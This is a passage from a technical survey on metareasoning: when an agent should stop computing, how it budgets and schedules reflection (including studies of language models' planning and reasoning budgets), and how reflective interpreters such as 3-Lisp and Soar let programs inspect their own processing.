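Finding the optimal policy can require considering a huge number of sequences of computations. Under a common shortcut, the **myopic policy**, the agent considers only what would happen if it performed one more computation and then acted. It keeps computing if the best single computation is worth the resources it uses, and stops otherwise.

The myopic policy can stop too early but never too late. It computes only when one computation followed by action is better than acting now, and in that case the optimal policy computes too, because stopping can't be optimal. But the optimal policy may also continue when the myopic policy stops, because several computations together may be worth doing when none is worth doing alone.

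Suppose the delivery robot knows a shortcut over two drawbridges. It earns 1 if both are down and 0 if either is up, while the ordinary road always earns 0.6. Each bridge is independently down with probability one half, and the robot can work out the position of either from its timetable, which reduces its earnings by 0.01. The shortcut's expected value is initially 0.25. If the robot finds that the first bridge is down, that value rises only to 0.5, still below 0.6. One computation cannot change the robot's choice, so the myopic policy stops and the robot earns 0.6.

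A better policy is to work out the first bridge's position and go on to the second only if the first is down. With probability one quarter, both are down and the robot gains 0.4 by switching, so the expected gain is 0.1. The robot always does the first computation and does the second half the time, which reduces the result by 0.015 on average. The policy's average net value is 0.685.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", although their Othello program that used it soundly beat an alpha-beta search. Hay and colleagues show that stopping is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that further computations could lead to. The bridge example does not meet this condition, because a myopic robot that found the first bridge down would check the second.

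Hay and colleagues also propose a less restrictive shortcut, the **blinkered policy**, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers only one action at a time. It would find the better plan in the bridges example because both computations concern the same route. In a test with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the myopic policy, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

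### The effort of finding the policy

These theorems guarantee that the agent eventually stops thinking about the world, but they don't cover the effort of finding the policy that determines when it stops. For a single risky option with an unknown success rate, that effort grows in proportion to 1/c², where c is the penalty for each simulation, so halving the penalty roughly quadruples the work. Hay and colleagues recommend computing the optimal policy mainly when the penalty for each simulation is high or the decision is critical.

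The policy is also only as good as the agent's beliefs about its own computations. If the robot trusts a faulty timetable, it may correctly calculate that another check isn't worthwhile and then drive up to a raised bridge. Nothing in the calculation tests those beliefs, so the regress of checking arises again.

To end the regress of procedures, Icard proposes a monitor that runs before every step and decides only whether to think or act. It would respond to a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake, more like a reflex than a deliberation. If it triggers more thought, the agent can consider questions at any level, including how to answer an earlier question. The monitor would then take so little effort that it could be ignored in the accounting, as Hacking wanted. This is a plausible way to get an agent started, but Icard left testing it to future work, and the monitor could be fast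 and still respond to the wrong cues.

### Learning the policy beforehand

The agent need not solve the metalevel problem at the moment of decision. Its designer can solve it in advance, or the agent can learn a policy through practice and then apply it cheaply. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, developed a learning method for this purpose. They start from the observation that, when more computation tends to improve decisions, the benefit of thinking on lies between the benefit of a single step and that of perfect information. Their program estimates the value of a computation as

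w₁ × one-step gain + w₂ × perfect information + w₃ × relevant information − w₄ × cost.

The one-step gain is the value used in the myopic policy before subtracting the penalty for computation. "Relevant information" is the value of knowing everything about the part of the problem the computation concerns. The first three weights add up to one, and the fourth accounts for the penalty for later computations. The program learns the weights by trying different sets over many practice decisions and keeping those that yield the most reward after subtracting the penalty for computation.

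Callaway and colleagues tested the method on choices among two to five options, with up to 24 simulations before each choice. Averaged over a range of penalties for computation, the learned policy scored 0.6535, which was 99.1 per cent of the optimal 0.6596. The myopic policy scored 0.60, and a policy that always ran as many simulations as allowed scored only 0.20. A general-purpose deep learning system scored 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice episodes. Because the problems were small enough to calculate the optimum exactly, the tests are good evidence that a few well-chosen quantities can replace most of the calculation in such problems. Callaway and colleagues also report that in a simulated emergency, where a manager decides which cities to evacuate before a tornado, the method saved enough to cover the cost of running it.

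Practice also takes computing time. For a simpler problem, in which the program only had to decide when to stop, training used 500 rounds of 2,500 practice decisions each, or 1.25 million in total. That can be worthwhile for a robot that will make similar decisions for years, but not for one that faces a problem once. A robot that trains between deliveries also has to divide its time between planning and reflection.

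The learned policy is less reliable in unfamiliar situations. In the same stopping problem, Callaway and colleagues calculated the true value of computation and the weights that best fitted it. When the penalty for each computation was 0.001, perfect information had a weight of 0.76 and the one-step gain had a weight of 0.46. When the penalty was 0.1, perfect information had a weight of zero and the myopic rule was exactly right. Weights that suit an agent with plenty of time may therefore lead it to think for too long when time is short.

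Icard describes a similar limit in a program that picks one of three sorting methods based on the length of a list. It runs faster than any of the three alone, but its rule applies only to sorting, and it couldn't use new facts about how fast its methods are. Likewise, if the delivery robot has learned on ordinary days that ten seconds of search is enough, it may apply the same rule on a day when floods have closed half the bridges. To do better, it would have to notice that its past experience no longer applies and work out again how much thinking is worthwhile, which takes the effort that learning was supposed to save.

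## How much time should reflection get, and when should it happen?

An agent can only find out that an old rule no longer works by examining itself, and the delivery robot has to take the time for this from its deliveries. Self-inspection also uses memory, and the agent could have used both the time and the memory for something else. Either the agent or its designer has to decide how much time to give to self-inspection and when it should happen.

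### A budget with three parts

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time an agent needs for a problem into three parts:

t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ.

Here tₑ is the time spent solving the problem, and tₘ is the time spent on metareasoning, such as looking for a better way to set the problem up. tₘₘ is the time needed to decide how to divide the remaining time between solving and metareasoning.

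Horvitz and Breese stop the regress of procedures at tₘₘ by making that time constant. They describe the usual course of problem solving with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers, and they solve it in advance for the best division of time. The agent only has to insert the numbers for its current problem, which takes the same short time for every problem. If the formula is right, the division is already the best one, so another level of analysis could save at most tₘₘ.

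Their simplest example is a doctor who is waiting for a program's advice on treatment while the patient gets worse. The program has an answer ready whenever the doctor stops it, and the answer improves with time. Horvitz and Breese call this flexible computation, but the more common name is an **anytime algorithm**. After tₑ seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−k·tₑ), where a complete answer is worth 1 and *k* measures how quickly the program approaches it. Each second of delay costs *c*. The net value is therefore

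u = 1 − e^(−k·tₑ) − c(tₑ + tₘₘ).

The program should stop computing when another second would add only as much value as the delay would take away, which happens at tₑ = ln(k/c)/k. Horvitz and Breese set *k* at 0.1 and the analysis time at 0.01 seconds. If *c* is 0.04, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If *c* is 0.08, it should compute for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

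The time spent on analysis affects whether the analysis is worth doing, but not when the program should stop thinking, because the analysis is over before the thinking starts. Acting at once, without analysis, has a value of zero in this model. Horvitz and Breese do not calculate the break-even times, but the same formula implies that the analysis is better than acting at once if it takes less than about 5.8 seconds in the first case and 0.27 seconds in the second. A half-second analysis would therefore be worth doing in the first case, where delay does little harm, but not in the second, where it does more.

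The limit is lower if the agent has a reasonable habit to fall back on. An agent that always thinks for 2.23 seconds gets a net value of 0.11 when *c* is 0.04, so an analysis has to take less than about 3 seconds to beat the habit.

All of this depends on *k* and *c*. Suppose that *c* is 0.04 and the agent believes that *k* is 0.1, but it is really 0.05. The agent will think for 9.16 seconds and get a net value of about 0.001, although 4.5 seconds would have given it 0.02. The constant ends the regress of procedures, but someone still has to check the value of *k*. Horvitz and Breese expected to get such numbers from experiments on the problem solver, so designers would do part of the reflection beforehand.

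In their fuller model, metareasoning also speeds up the later work. Suppose that *k* starts at 0.1, that each second of planning adds 0.1 to it, and that the agent needs an answer worth 90 per cent of a complete one. Without planning, this takes 23 seconds. The best division is 3.8 seconds of planning and 4.8 seconds of solving, or 8.6 seconds in total. But if each second of planning added only 0.004 to *k*, the agent should not plan at all. The best share of time to spend planning therefore depends on the agent, and Horvitz and Breese say that it can be large or close to nothing.

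### Thinking or acting, one step at a time

Unlike the doctor's program, which thinks once before the doctor acts, a Mars rover in the path of a sandstorm has to keep alternating between planning and moving, and the storm gets closer while the rover plans. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) treat each step as a choice between running the planner a little longer and taking the action it currently recommends. The agent's state combines its situation in the world with the internal condition of its planner, as in the later work of Budd and colleagues. This gives another Markov decision process, and solving it means finding the way of alternating that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.

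Lin and colleagues prove that this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than the original one, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the time the planner needs for the original. To prove this, they run the planner until it finishes, record every internal condition it passes through, pair each condition with every situation in the world, and solve the resulting problem by a standard method. A world with 10,000 situations and a planner with 1,000 internal conditions would give 10 million pairs.

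As Lin and colleagues explain, the result is of little help to a rover that must act quickly, because by the time the planner has finished, the rover no longer needs to know how long to run it. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will get from each internal condition to the next. And "polynomially harder" can still mean much slower, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is a meta-metareasoning problem and starts the regress again. The top-level analysis here takes longer than solving the problem it is meant to help with, whereas Horvitz and Breese's took a hundredth of a second.

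Lin and colleagues therefore replace the exact solution with a quick estimate at every step. Like the myopic policy, the estimate allows for only one more step of thinking. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, which falls as planning continues. They assume that the next fall is equally likely to be any size between zero and the size of the last one. In the better of their two versions, the bounds of all the actions fall together.

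Suppose a rover's best action has a bound of 20, which last fell by 1, and a rival action has a bound of 22, which last fell by 6. If the next falls are more than 40 per cent as large as the last ones, the rival will have the lower bound. Averaged over the possibilities, one more step of thinking would save 0.9 units of cost, so the step is worthwhile if it adds less than that to the cost. If the rival's bound had last fallen by only 2, the rival could not overtake, and the rover should act without thinking further.

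The calculation takes time proportional to the number of available actions. That number is fixed and small for most robots, so the regress ends with a quick calculation at the top level, as it does for Horvitz and Breese. The experiments penalize thinking steps and moves, but add no separate penalty for computing the estimate.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 100-by-100 grid where winds push the agent, and averaged 1,000 runs for each condition. They compared it with agents that planned for a set number of cycles at the start and agents that planned with a fixed probability at each step. The table gives the cost of following the agent's crude starting rule and that of following a perfect plan that took no time to find.

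| Test world | Starting rule | Perfect plan | Result of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, varying the price of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | Beat every rival at every price |
| Random winds, varying the price of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | Beat every rival at every price |
| Thinking and moving very expensive on the first square | 979 | 113.5 | Did well by leaving before planning further |
| Wind carries the agent away while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | Gained little |
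| The same, with a helpful wind along the top edge | 119.4 | 66 | Did much better than without that wind |

The fourth world shows how the method can fail. On a square it has never visited, the agent has no record of earlier decreases in the bounds, so it follows its rule and thinks. While it thinks, the wind carries it to another unfamiliar square, where it has to think again. Agents that planned for one to three cycles at the start and then only acted came close to the best possible result.

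Lin and colleagues also tried predicting several thinking steps ahead, but errors built up and performance was poor. Looking further ahead helped in the drawbridge example because the robot knew all the probabilities, but it can make performance worse when each prediction is based on another rough prediction.

### Reflecting at fixed intervals

An agent can avoid these calculations by reflecting on a timetable. Suppose that a review of the delivery robot's log takes 10 minutes, that the city changes enough to make its search limit wrong about once in 100 days, and that a wrong limit wastes 8 minutes a day until the next review corrects it. With a review every T days, the robot loses on average

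10/T + (8/100)(T/2) minutes a day.

The first part is the time spent on reviews, and the second is the time lost to wrong limits that no review has caught yet. Their sum is smallest, at 1.3 minutes a day, when T is about 16 days. It is 1.7 minutes a day with weekly reviews and 1.5 with monthly ones, so the exact interval hardly matters within this range. Daily reviews, as before, take more time than they save.

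This calculation assumes that a review's only drawback is the time it takes, but frequent reflection can also make behaviour erratic. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning When to Plan* with agents built on large language models, which are programs trained to produce text. The agents played Crafter, a survival game on a grid, and searched a network while seeing only the part nearest to them. Some never wrote a plan, some wrote a new one at every step, and others wrote one every two, four, eight or more steps. Across 100 runs of each task, agents that planned at an intermediate interval performed best.

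Both tasks paused while the agent planned, so the extra planning caused no delay. Planning at every step still made the results worse, and in the network, agents that did this doubled back more often than any others. Paglieri and colleagues therefore list three drawbacks of planning: the text the model has to produce, the delay, and the instability that comes from dropping one imperfect plan for another. They suspect that the accumulating old plans also distract the model from what matters. The delivery robot would have a similar problem if it reset its search limit after every trip, because each traffic jam would change the limit.

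Reflecting at fixed intervals suits an agent whose surroundings change slowly and whose reviews always take about the same time. The agent needs no sensors or estimates to decide when to reflect. But a fault that appears the day after a review stays until the next one, however serious it is.

### Watching the work as it goes on

Anytime algorithms allow a more responsive schedule, because the agent can look at the current answer and decide whether to continue. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, start from a performance profile, a table of how likely the algorithm is to reach each level of quality after each amount of time. The agent can use the profile alone to set the running time in advance if progress hardly varies between problems, but if it varies a lot, the agent can gain by checking the algorithm's progress during the run.

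The simplest check is again the myopic one. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that it gives the best possible result if the check takes almost no time and if further computation never becomes worthwhile again once it has stopped being so. The second condition holds when improvements get smaller as the answer gets better and each further moment of delay does at least as much harm as the last. The check fails for algorithms that make no progress for a while and then improve a great deal, because the agent stops before the improvement comes.

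To get past such stretches, Hansen and Zilberstein work backwards from the latest possible stopping time. For each level of quality at each moment, they calculate whether it is better to stop or continue, taking all later decisions into account. The number of calculations grows with the number of moments and with the square of the number of quality levels, so 10 levels and 40 moments need roughly 4,000. A designer can do these in advance, so the agent only has to look up the answer in a table.

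The rule can be even simpler in some settings. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that Hammar and colleagues studied programs that repeatedly refine their own answers and found a stopping threshold that does not depend on how many rounds remain.

Checking can itself be expensive. A robot may have to pause its search and simulate a route to see how good it is. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore let the agent choose both how long to run before the next check and whether to check at all. If *q* is the current quality, *t* the time, *d* the length of the next run and *C* the price of a check, the agent picks the *d* and the option with the highest value:

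- stop after *d* without checking: the average of U(q′, t + d);
- check after *d*: the average of V(q′, t + d), minus C.

The averages are over the possible new qualities q′. U is the value of acting on an answer of that quality at that time, and V is the value of continuing optimally from there.

Suppose that the delivery robot loses 2 points for every 10 seconds of search. After 10 seconds, its route is equally likely to be good, worth 10 points, or poor, worth 4. Another 10 seconds always produces a good route. If the robot stops after 10 seconds without checking the route, it gets 5 points on average. If it searches for 20 seconds without checking, it gets 6. If it checks after 10 seconds and continues only when the route is poor, it averages 7 points minus any points lost by checking. So if checking loses more than 1 point, the robot should search for the full 20 seconds without checking.

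*Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (Hansen, 1994) applies the same idea to checking the outside world while carrying out a plan. If checking uses time or other resources, the best strategy is usually to check after some actions but not all. The interval between checks can also change with the situation. A robot might check its position more often in a crowded street than in an empty one.

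Planned checks suit work that the agent repeats often enough to build a reliable profile, but they require measuring quality during the work, which can be hard. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, where the best tour might have a length of 100 in one case and 250 in another. Nobody knows the best length until the search is over, so the length of the current tour doesn't show how close it is to the best. The agent can sometimes calculate a limit on the size of this gap and use that in place of the true quality. Otherwise it needs an estimate, and someone has to check that the estimate is sound.

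### Waiting for a failure or a surprise

An agent can also leave its methods alone until something goes wrong. This takes almost no effort while things go well, and the agent reflects when it has a specific problem to examine. Paglieri and colleagues expect a new plan to be most useful after a surprising observation, and as the old plan fits the situation less well over time. The cognitive architecture Soar uses this kind of trigger. It begins to reason about its own problem solving when it reaches an impasse.

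But some bad methods never cause a failure. The delivery robot's forty-second search only made it slower than necessary, so a robot that reflected only after a failure would still be searching for that long.

The trigger can also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose a robot makes twenty trips a day and reviews its methods after each late one. If one trip in a hundred is late through bad luck alone, the robot will do a needless review every five days on average. It could wait for three late trips in a week, but then a real fault would have longer to do damage. Waiting for trouble therefore works best for sudden, obvious faults, and an agent that relies on it still needs an occasional routine review to find less noticeable ones.

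If a task has a deadline, an agent that waits for it to fail before checking on it will check too late. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, calculate when to check from how long the task takes, what it costs to run and what meeting the deadline is worth. If these figures are unknown, the agent can learn the same rule through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. In *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty* (1993), Hansen and Cohen add the cost of monitoring to a Markov decision process, so that standard learning methods can find a good schedule.

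### Learning when to think

Learning a schedule is useful when the right moment to reflect depends on many features of the situation that no designer can list. Some self-modifying agents also learn when to evaluate earlier changes to themselves. But most of the recent evidence comes from language models that learn when to plan or how long to reason within a task, and it is of little help in deciding when an agent should review a lasting change.

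Paglieri and colleagues first tried instructing a model to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either always or never. They then trained a smaller model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model planned every two to twelve steps. It then played by itself and received a reward for progress, minus a penalty for the length of its plans. Without the imitation stage, a model that was free to plan did worse than one that never planned.

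The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.387 in Crafter, while an untrained model with 70 billion scored 0.379. The smaller model also used 85 per cent fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. This reduction in tokens is more impressive than the difference in score, which is tiny and may reflect the fact that only the smaller model had practised the game. According to another language model that acted as judge, the reward stage raised the share of plans that the agent completed from 16 to 20 per cent, and the share that it replaced for good reason from 35 to 41 per cent.

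**Reasoning models** are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. A natural way to train them to stop in time is to reward them for the value of computation. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues in which the reward for a chain of reasoning is

log(probability of the correct answer with the chain ÷ probability without it) − γ × number of tokens.

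Suppose the penalty per token, γ, is 0.001. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 can then be about 1,390 tokens long before the penalty outweighs the gain. A chain that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 can be only about 54 tokens long. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

Other reasoning models seem to be much worse at stopping at the right moment. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) finds that making chains of reasoning longer stops improving answers beyond a certain length. Models with more training or greater ability were hardly better at stopping in time. The paper attributes much of this problem to how programs pick each next piece of text, which it says hides better answers that the model could have produced.

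*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models can divide their effort between problems. Seven models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. Each model could see how many points each question was worth and had a single token budget for the whole exam. It could answer the questions in any order and skip any of them.

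The models mostly worked through the questions in order. Fan and colleagues measured how closely effort correlated with a question's position and point value, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. In 20-question exams, the correlation was −0.48 for position, so later questions tended to get less effort, and only 0.11 for points. The five models the researchers ran themselves did serious work on 80 per cent of the questions in the short exams but only 40 per cent in the long ones. In one set of 10-question exams, the models spent 32 per cent of their tokens on questions they got wrong even with a very generous allowance for each.

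Fan and colleagues also gave each question an equal share of the tokens and had the models solve it separately. When the models divided the tokens themselves instead, they scored 2.6 points more on average with 5 questions. With 20 questions, all seven scored lower, by 5.0 points on average. Part of this drop may arise because a model that sees one question at a time has no others to distract it. Telling the models to plan their allocation made them spread their effort over more questions, but they did not favour the valuable ones.

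A learned schedule may therefore work on the kind of task where the model learned it but fail on tasks where extra thinking has different consequences. Extra reasoning always uses tokens, but in an exam it also leaves fewer for the other questions. The seven models were open-weight models of moderate size and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may do better.

Training on the shared allowance itself seems to help. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to decide whether to attempt it, then rewarded them for their total score under a strict limit. The largest improvement in mathematics over the best rival method with the same underlying model was 417 per cent, or a little over five times the rival's score. Fan and colleagues note that these models still had to take the problems in a fixed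 order.

Another approach is to have a separate part of the system set the schedule. *Re-FORC* (2025) predicts how much reward further reasoning would bring, and uses this to choose whether to continue, stop or pass the problem to a different model. *MetaCtrl* (2026) adds a controller that keeps reassessing whether more reasoning is worthwhile as the chain develops. Oh and Gobet argue that the assessment should begin before the model writes anything, because models that start with a poor approach seldom recover from it. They cite an accuracy loss of roughly 20 per cent from such starts, but they have not tested their own design.

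*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) goes furthest in this direction, with an agent that only decides what reasoning to do next. On four benchmarks and with three leading models, the agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also kept improving with larger budgets, while direct control often levelled off. According to the paper, deciding what work to do becomes work in its own right as runs grow longer. The time such an agent spends deciding is no longer the small constant that Horvitz and Breese relied on, so it has to be budgeted like any other work.

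## How can a program inspect and change the process that runs it?

To reflect, an agent needs access to its own reasoning. The delivery robot has needed little access so far, because it only reads a log and rewrites one number. To change how it searches, it would have to examine a search in progress and alter the steps that follow. *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Maes, 1987) defines computational reflection as computation that a system does about its own computation and that may change it. Everyday examples in the paper include keeping performance statistics, tracing faults and deciding what to compute next.

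An **interpreter** is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. As it runs, it keeps track of the expression it is processing, the environment (what each name currently stands for), and the continuation (the work left to do after that expression is evaluated). Suppose a program computes 10 + 5 × n, where n is 2. When the interpreter reaches the multiplication, the expression is 5 × n, the environment gives n the value 2, and the continuation is "add 10 and finish".

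This state ordinarily stays inside the interpreter. Brian Cantwell Smith's *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982) and *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) present 3-Lisp, a language that gives programs access to it. A 3-Lisp program can define a **reflective procedure**, which runs as though it were part of the interpreter. The procedure can obtain the expression, environment and continuation as data, change them, and let the interpreter resume with the changed versions.

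### One reflective call

Lisp puts the operation first, so (+ 2 2) means 2 + 2. Consider the program

(+ 10 (catch stop (* 5 (stop 2)))).

*The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) defines the reflective procedure "catch" in a few lines. "Catch" lets a program abandon a computation midway, through an exit that this program calls "stop".

1. The interpreter comes to the "catch" expression. Its continuation at this point is "add 10 and finish".
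2. It looks up "catch" and finds a tag that marks the procedure as reflective. An ordinary procedure would receive the values of its arguments, but "catch" receives the unprocessed text, together with the current environment and continuation.
3. "Catch" adds an entry for "stop" to the environment. The entry is another reflective procedure, which holds the saved continuation "add 10 and finish". "Catch" then returns (* 5 (stop 2)) to the interpreter with the new environment.
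4. The interpreter starts the multiplication and reaches (stop 2). The continuation is now "multiply by 5, add 10 and finish". "Stop" discards it and has the interpreter process 2 with the saved continuation instead.
5. The interpreter adds 10 to 2 and finishes with 12.

Without the early exit, the program would have multiplied 2 by 5 and finished with 20. A route planner could use the same method to stop a search early and return the best route found so far.

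The access is wide but incomplete. Des Rivières notes that 3-Lisp's description of its interpreter leaves out error handling, input and output, and memory management, so a program cannot examine or change those parts through it.

### An interpreter for every interpreter

Smith wrote the 3-Lisp interpreter in 3-Lisp, which lets a 3-Lisp program reflect on the interpreter's own processing. Because the interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, it needs an interpreter too. Des Rivières numbers the levels. The user's program runs at level 0, its interpreter at level 1, the interpreter of that interpreter at level 2, and so on without end. A reflective procedure called from level 0 runs at level 1, and if it calls another reflective procedure, that one runs at level 2.

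The 3-Lisp tower is infinite, but finite towers of this kind are common. For example, a BASIC program may run on an interpreter written in machine language, which runs on microcode inside the chip.

The tower is much easier to handle than the regress of procedures, which it resembles. When an agent chooses how to choose, each level can raise a new question, as the wage did for Mongin's firm. In the tower, every level above the user's program runs the same interpreter, which the designer has already written, until a program puts something different there.

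### How a finite machine runs the tower

Des Rivières calls a level "boring" if it processes only the interpreter's standard code. If a program defines no reflective procedures of its own, level 1 is not boring, because it processes the user's program. But level 2 processes only the interpreter at level 1, level 3 processes only the interpreter at level 2, and so on. A machine can leave out all the boring levels without changing any result.

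In their place, it needs one built-in interpreter, written in machine code for instance, that gives the same results as the interpreter written in 3-Lisp. Des Rivières calls the built-in interpreter G. Without user-defined reflective procedures, 3-Lisp is a fairly conventional language, so programmers can build G by standard methods.

If a programmer defines "catch", the program runs new code at level 1, which G alone cannot handle. Inserting one real copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter solves this. G runs the copy and the copy runs the program, so G can run the new code at level 1 as part of an ordinary program. A program that runs its own code at levels 1 and 2 needs two copies, and the same method works for any finite number of levels.

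Often nobody can tell in advance how many levels a program will use. In that case, the machine can start with no copies and restart the program with one more whenever G encounters something it can't handle. G has to record every exchange with the outside world and replay it after a restart, because otherwise the delivery robot might deliver the same parcel twice.

Restarting repeats a lot of work, so des Rivières suggests creating the missing level when the program needs it. Neighbouring levels are so closely related that the machine may be able to work out what state the missing level would have been in, then continue as if that level had been there all along.

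Ideally, the machine would also drop a level that had become boring again. This is riskier, because the user's code may have left something there that takes effect later, and dropping the level would lose that effect. Des Rivières thinks it is very hard in general to tell when dropping a level is safe, but he expects an efficient method for interpreters that, like 3-Lisp's, pass the existing continuation along at each procedure call instead of adding to it.

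A program that keeps calling for higher levels never finishes. Des Rivières compares it to a procedure that calls itself forever, which an implementation doesn't have to handle.

### Keeping the description true

An agent can evaluate itself properly only if its self-description is accurate and stays accurate when the agent changes. Maes requires the description to be **causally connected** to what it describes, so that a change in either produces the corresponding change in the other. In her example, a program steers a robot arm and keeps a record of the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the recorded position changes, and if the program changes the recorded position, the arm moves.

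Suppose the delivery robot keeps its search limit in a settings file, but the route planner uses its own copy of the number. An engineer cuts the planner's copy from forty seconds to ten and forgets to update the file. At the next review, the robot calculates that its twenty daily searches take over thirteen minutes, when they actually take a little over three. The mismatch does more damage when the file changes and the planner's copy doesn't. If the robot changes the file to five seconds, the planner still searches for ten. The robot then compares its rounds before and after the edit, finds no difference, and concludes that it can safely halve its search time.

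In 3-Lisp, the description that a program reads is also the code of the interpreter that runs it, so there is only one copy. Maes calls this procedural reflection. The drawback is that the same code has to be easy to reason about and fast to run, and these aims often conflict.

In declarative reflection, a system's description of itself consists of statements such as "planning takes at most ten seconds." A robot could reason about that statement without reading any of the planner's code. But the interpreter has to make the statement true, which is much harder than running a program. In 1987, Maes considered it an open question to what extent anyone could build such systems.

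Her own language, 3-KRS, uses procedural reflection. Its programs consist of objects, each with a meta-object that specifies how the object behaves, for example how it prints itself or responds to a message. A programmer can temporarily attach a meta-object that prints a report before and after a step, without changing the object itself. Meta-objects are objects too, so they have meta-objects of their own, but 3-KRS creates each one only when a program needs it. A built-in interpreter checks whether a meta-object departs from the standard behaviour. If it doesn't, the interpreter handles the operation directly.

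This shortcut weakens the guarantee that the description is true. In 3-KRS, as in 3-Lisp, the built-in interpreter has to behave exactly like the one that programs can read. If the built-in interpreter contains an error, a program won't find it by studying the readable version, so the designers have to check from outside that the two match.

### Moving up only at an impasse

A 3-Lisp program moves up a level wherever its programmer has placed a reflective call. Soar, which Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) present in *Soar* as an architecture for general intelligence, moves up a level when it lacks the knowledge to continue.

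A Soar agent selects "operators", which are steps of reasoning or actions in the world. Some of its rules propose operators, and others add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another. A fixed decision procedure then reads the preferences and selects an operator. As Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains, an impasse arises in three situations:

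- no rule proposes an operator;
- rules propose several operators, but the preferences are insufficient or contradictory;
- the same operator stays selected, usually because the agent doesn't know how to carry it out.

Newell and colleagues illustrate this with the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small board. In one position, three moves are possible, and if no preference favours any of them, Soar sets up a subgoal of choosing one. The agent works on this subgoal with the same kinds of rules and operators it uses for the puzzle. It may plan ahead, search its memory or look for information in the outside world. Once it produces a suitable preference, the decision procedure can select a move. If the agent gets stuck on the subgoal, Soar sets up another, and Newell and colleagues put no limit on the number of levels.

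Routine decisions therefore need no meta-level. Soar also does not need a separate module for reasoning about itself, unlike some other architectures that Laird mentions. An impasse can also occur when nothing is wrong, because some actions take time in the real world. The agent then usually waits.

A Soar agent has less control over its own workings than a 3-Lisp program has. It can add rules and preferences, but it cannot rewrite the procedure that turns preferences into a choice. This limit makes the system easier to keep stable, but it also prevents the agent from repairing a fault in that procedure.

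The larger weakness is that an impasse reveals missing or conflicting knowledge, but not false knowledge. Soar turns the results of its subgoals into new rules, a process called chunking. Newell and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are sometimes too general and that the 1987 version could not recover from such errors. A rule that is too general may still supply a clear preference. The decision procedure then chooses without an impasse, so nothing prompts the agent to examine the rule.

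### The overhead of the layers

Each layer of interpretation slows a program down, and the effects multiply. If an interpreter takes ten steps for every step of the program it runs, a ten-second search takes 100 seconds with one extra layer and nearly seventeen minutes with two. Des Rivières wrote that the slowdown is typically orders of magnitude, so he wanted a machine that never runs more levels than it needs.

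Another remedy is to compile the layers together. Amin and Rompf (2018), in *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters*, give the example of a Python program that runs on software built for one type of chip, while a JavaScript virtual machine emulates that chip on a different type. The interpreters in such a tower repeat much of their work. Each time an interpreter computes x + x × x, it has to recognise the addition and the multiplication and look up x. Recognising the operations depends only on the program's text, so a compiler can do it once in advance, leaving code that multiplies x by itself and adds x.

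An interpreter becomes a compiler if it writes out an instruction wherever it would normally carry one out. Programmers could convert every interpreter in a tower separately, but each program would then pass through a series of compilers. That approach also fails in a reflective tower, where execution can jump between levels. Amin and Rompf instead write each interpreter so that it can either run a program or generate code. Only the interpreter closest to the user's program issues instructions to generate code, and the others pass them down to the base language. This produces a single compiler that translates the user's program directly and removes the overhead of interpretation, however many layers are in between. Amin and Rompf demonstrate this in small languages built for the purpose, a setting they call idealized but realistic.

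The compiled program keeps any changes the user made to the interpreters. If a modified interpreter counts how often a program reads its variables, the compiled code includes the instructions for counting. A robot could monitor its planner this way and be slowed only by the counting, not by another layer of interpretation.

But compiled code is a second copy of the system's rules, so it can become outdated, like the number in the robot's settings file. If a program changes its interpreter after compilation, the old code still follows the old rules. Purple, a language that Amin and Rompf built with a conceptually infinite tower, lets programs recompile as they run, so that the code matches the changed interpreter. Black, an earlier reflective language, could not do this. Recompiling takes time, so it makes more sense for a change that the robot will keep for months than for one it tries on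 a single trip.

### Access without a verdict

Suppose the delivery robot uses this machinery to replace its route search with one that ignores bridge closures. Causal connection ensures that the new search takes effect, and compilation makes it run fast, whether or not it is any good. The interpreter's state contains the current expression, the values of names and the work still to do, but not the routes the old search would have found or any reason to prefer punctual deliveries to short rounds.

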